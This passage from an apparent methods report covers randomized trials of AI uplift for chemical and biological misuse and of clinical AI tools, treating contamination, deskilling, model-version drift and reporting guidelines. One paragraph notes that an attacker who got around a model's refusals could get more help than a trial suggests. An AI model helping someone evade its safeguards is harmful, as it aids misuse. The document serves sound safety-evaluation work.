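For a safety decision, the upper end of these ranges matters more than the middle. Solving the formula above for the true ratio gives R = m(1 − c)/(1 − mc), which shows how far contamination would move the upper limit of the main result. The AI use that participants admitted covers at most 1.3% of the comparison group's sessions, which would raise the limit from 2.62 to about 2.7. If one in ten comparison participants had secretly got the full benefit of AI, the limit would be 3.2. In this trial, contamination was probably a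 smaller problem than having only nine successes.

The trial could also understate what AI can do for a determined person. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before assignment, but a real attacker could practise for months. Several people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* had seen AI groups use the tool less than the researchers expected, while some had seen participants rely on it too much. Most thought that participants in trials meant to measure maximum capability should be trained in AI or already know it well. Training both groups keeps them comparable, but it also teaches the comparison group to use the tool it must avoid.

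The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Other trials have mostly been smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. One study of 15 teams found no significant effect (p = 0.64), and an OpenAI study of 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant effect. Two laboratory pilots had eight and ten participants. With five people in each group, the difference would not be statistically significant even if all five succeeded in one group and only two in the other, so several null results from trials this small provide little reassurance. The clearest positive result in the list comes from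 a computer-based test rather than laboratory work. In that test, AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a test of its protocol on volunteers, that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for such difficult studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step records show how useful this detail can be. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate, with an upper limit, of how much the model could help, and description alone can't provide that.

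### What people who run these trials report

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 trials. Seven of the trials dealt at least partly with misuse, and three were unlikely ever to be made public. The median trial had 110 participants. The interviewees were mostly American, and only one worked for an AI company, so readers may learn little from the study about how the companies run their own trials.

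One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials. Paskov and colleagues judge that the standard remedies for contamination work tolerably in other fields but are inadequate for language models.

A realistic trial should give participants strong reasons to succeed, because an attacker would be highly motivated. But paying them for good results also tempts the comparison group to cheat. Longer and more realistic trials have a similar problem, because they give participants more time and opportunities to talk to each other or use AI at home.

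Paskov and colleagues found little precedent in other fields for an intervention that changes during the trial. While their team was preparing a study, one interviewee noticed that a model had started to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. In a misuse trial, more refusals would lower the AI group's success rate, so the result would reflect the company's current safeguards as much as the model's knowledge. An attacker who got around those safeguards could get much more help than the trial suggests.

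Another interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem in the choice of comparison group. As AI spreads into ordinary tools, a realistic comparison group performs better, and each new model seems to add only a little. If five successive models each multiply the success rate by 1.2, every trial that compares a model with its predecessor finds a 20% improvement, but the five together multiply the rate by about 2.5. A developer can guard against this with two comparison groups, one with the AI that people already have and one with none. The difference between them shows how much risk earlier models have added.

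### Additions that widen what a trial can show

Several additions provide evidence about harm that the main comparison misses, and most cost far less than a larger trial.

**Audits of the AI's output and of what users did with it** need no comparison group, so contamination can't dilute their findings. The Kenyan audit found that about 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate, with a 95% range of only about 3% to 5.5%, even though the trial as a whole could not show whether such advice led to worse outcomes. If clinicians followed such advice as often as they followed the reviewed advice overall, they would at least partly follow it in about 32 of every 1,000 red alerts. An audit should also sample cases without an alert.

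**Scheduled AI-free cases** show whether users have lost skill, but only if some users never have the AI. Wang and Baiocchi propose a version they call a stepped double wedge. Researchers randomly assign some users to always have AI and others to never have it. A third group starts using AI at random dates, and a fourth starts with AI and loses it at random dates. Suppose the error rates in month six, invented for this example, are as follows:

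| History of AI use | Error rate in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 20% |
| First uses AI in month six | 15% |
| Has had AI since the start | 17% |
| Had AI since the start and loses it in month six | 24% |

Full rollout of the AI lowers the error rate by 3 points, from 20% to 17%. The AI prevented 5 errors per hundred on first use, so its benefit shrinks by 2 points as people get used to it, perhaps because they check its advice less or tire of it. People who lose the AI make 4 more errors per hundred than people who never had it, which is deskilling. A trial that compared only constant users with never-users would detect neither the shrinking benefit nor the deskilling.

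With five periods, the design needs ten different schedules, so each comparison draws on fewer users than in a simple trial. When there are few users, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning each one to have AI either always or never. Their method assumes that users don't influence each other and that the AI stays the same throughout. Where unaided work might endanger patients, researchers could use test cases instead of real ones.

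**Logs of outside AI use.** Blocking software works only on devices that researchers control. Researchers can compare an exit survey with network logs and screen recordings to get a range for how many comparison participants used AI, then put that range into the formula for the true ratio. They should also record how much participants used AI before the trial.

**Fixed model versions.** Hong and colleagues gave the AI group new models on days 28 and 35 of the study, so their result reflects more than one set of models. As in a stepped-wedge trial, researchers can ask the company to keep the model version fixed, or at least record which version produced each answer.

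**Stopping rules for harm.** A rule that compares only the two groups is unreliable if both are getting worse, so investigators also need a minimum standard based on earlier records, like the one suggested for colonoscopy. Early checks can also reveal little. If an AI seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one such case among the first 500 patients is only 39%.

Researchers can look for harms that develop slowly for months after the trial if they give the AI to a randomly chosen part of the comparison group later than to the rest, much like the delayed last step in a stepped-wedge trial.

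### What trial guidelines require

CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomized trials. Its AI extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items on topics such as the algorithm's version and how people interact with it. A companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial plans, including how investigators will handle model updates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that these frameworks neglect spillover because they don't account for people using AI without permission in shared workplaces.

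That paper offers 33 guidelines. The one most relevant to contamination is that researchers should track actual AI use with tools such as activity logs and screen recordings, analyse results by assigned condition first, and then estimate the effect among people who complied. Another is that they should decide in advance which harms to look for, including lost skill and over-reliance, and measure them the same way in both groups. These requirements are useful, but many of the trials described here would not have met them.

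The guidelines leave several gaps, however:

- **The unit of randomization.** The paper's main text advises matching it to how interference spreads, but none of the 33 guidelines deals with this choice. Researchers who use only the checklist could randomize patients without ever considering carryover.
- **Carryover within one person.** The paper's list of threats includes comparison participants who obtain the AI and colleagues who share its output. It has no entry for a user who takes habits from AI cases into cases without AI.
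- **Non-inferiority.** One guideline asks researchers to state whether a trial tests for superiority or non-inferiority. The advice to analyse by assigned condition first is the same for both, although contamination and low use make a harmful AI more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial.
- **Stopping for harm.** The guideline on stopping rules covers dropout, suspiciously fast answers and other problems with data quality. It doesn't mention stopping because the AI is hurting people.

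Two of the guidelines could make harm harder to detect. One recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, where most fields use 0.05. This protects against false claims of benefit. But if treatment failures rose from 2.0% to 2.5%, a trial as large as the Kenyan one would have about a 26% chance of detecting the rise at 0.05 and only about 7% at 0.005. The paper reduces this risk by advising researchers to plan larger trials, report confidence intervals and avoid dividing results into significant and non-significant. A regulator could also keep the 0.05 threshold for harms.

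The other guideline suggests offering AI to the comparison group after the study, for fairness. This is reasonable when the trial has shown that the AI helps, but when the trial has only failed to find a difference, offering the AI exposes more people to a tool of uncertain safety and ends the comparison.
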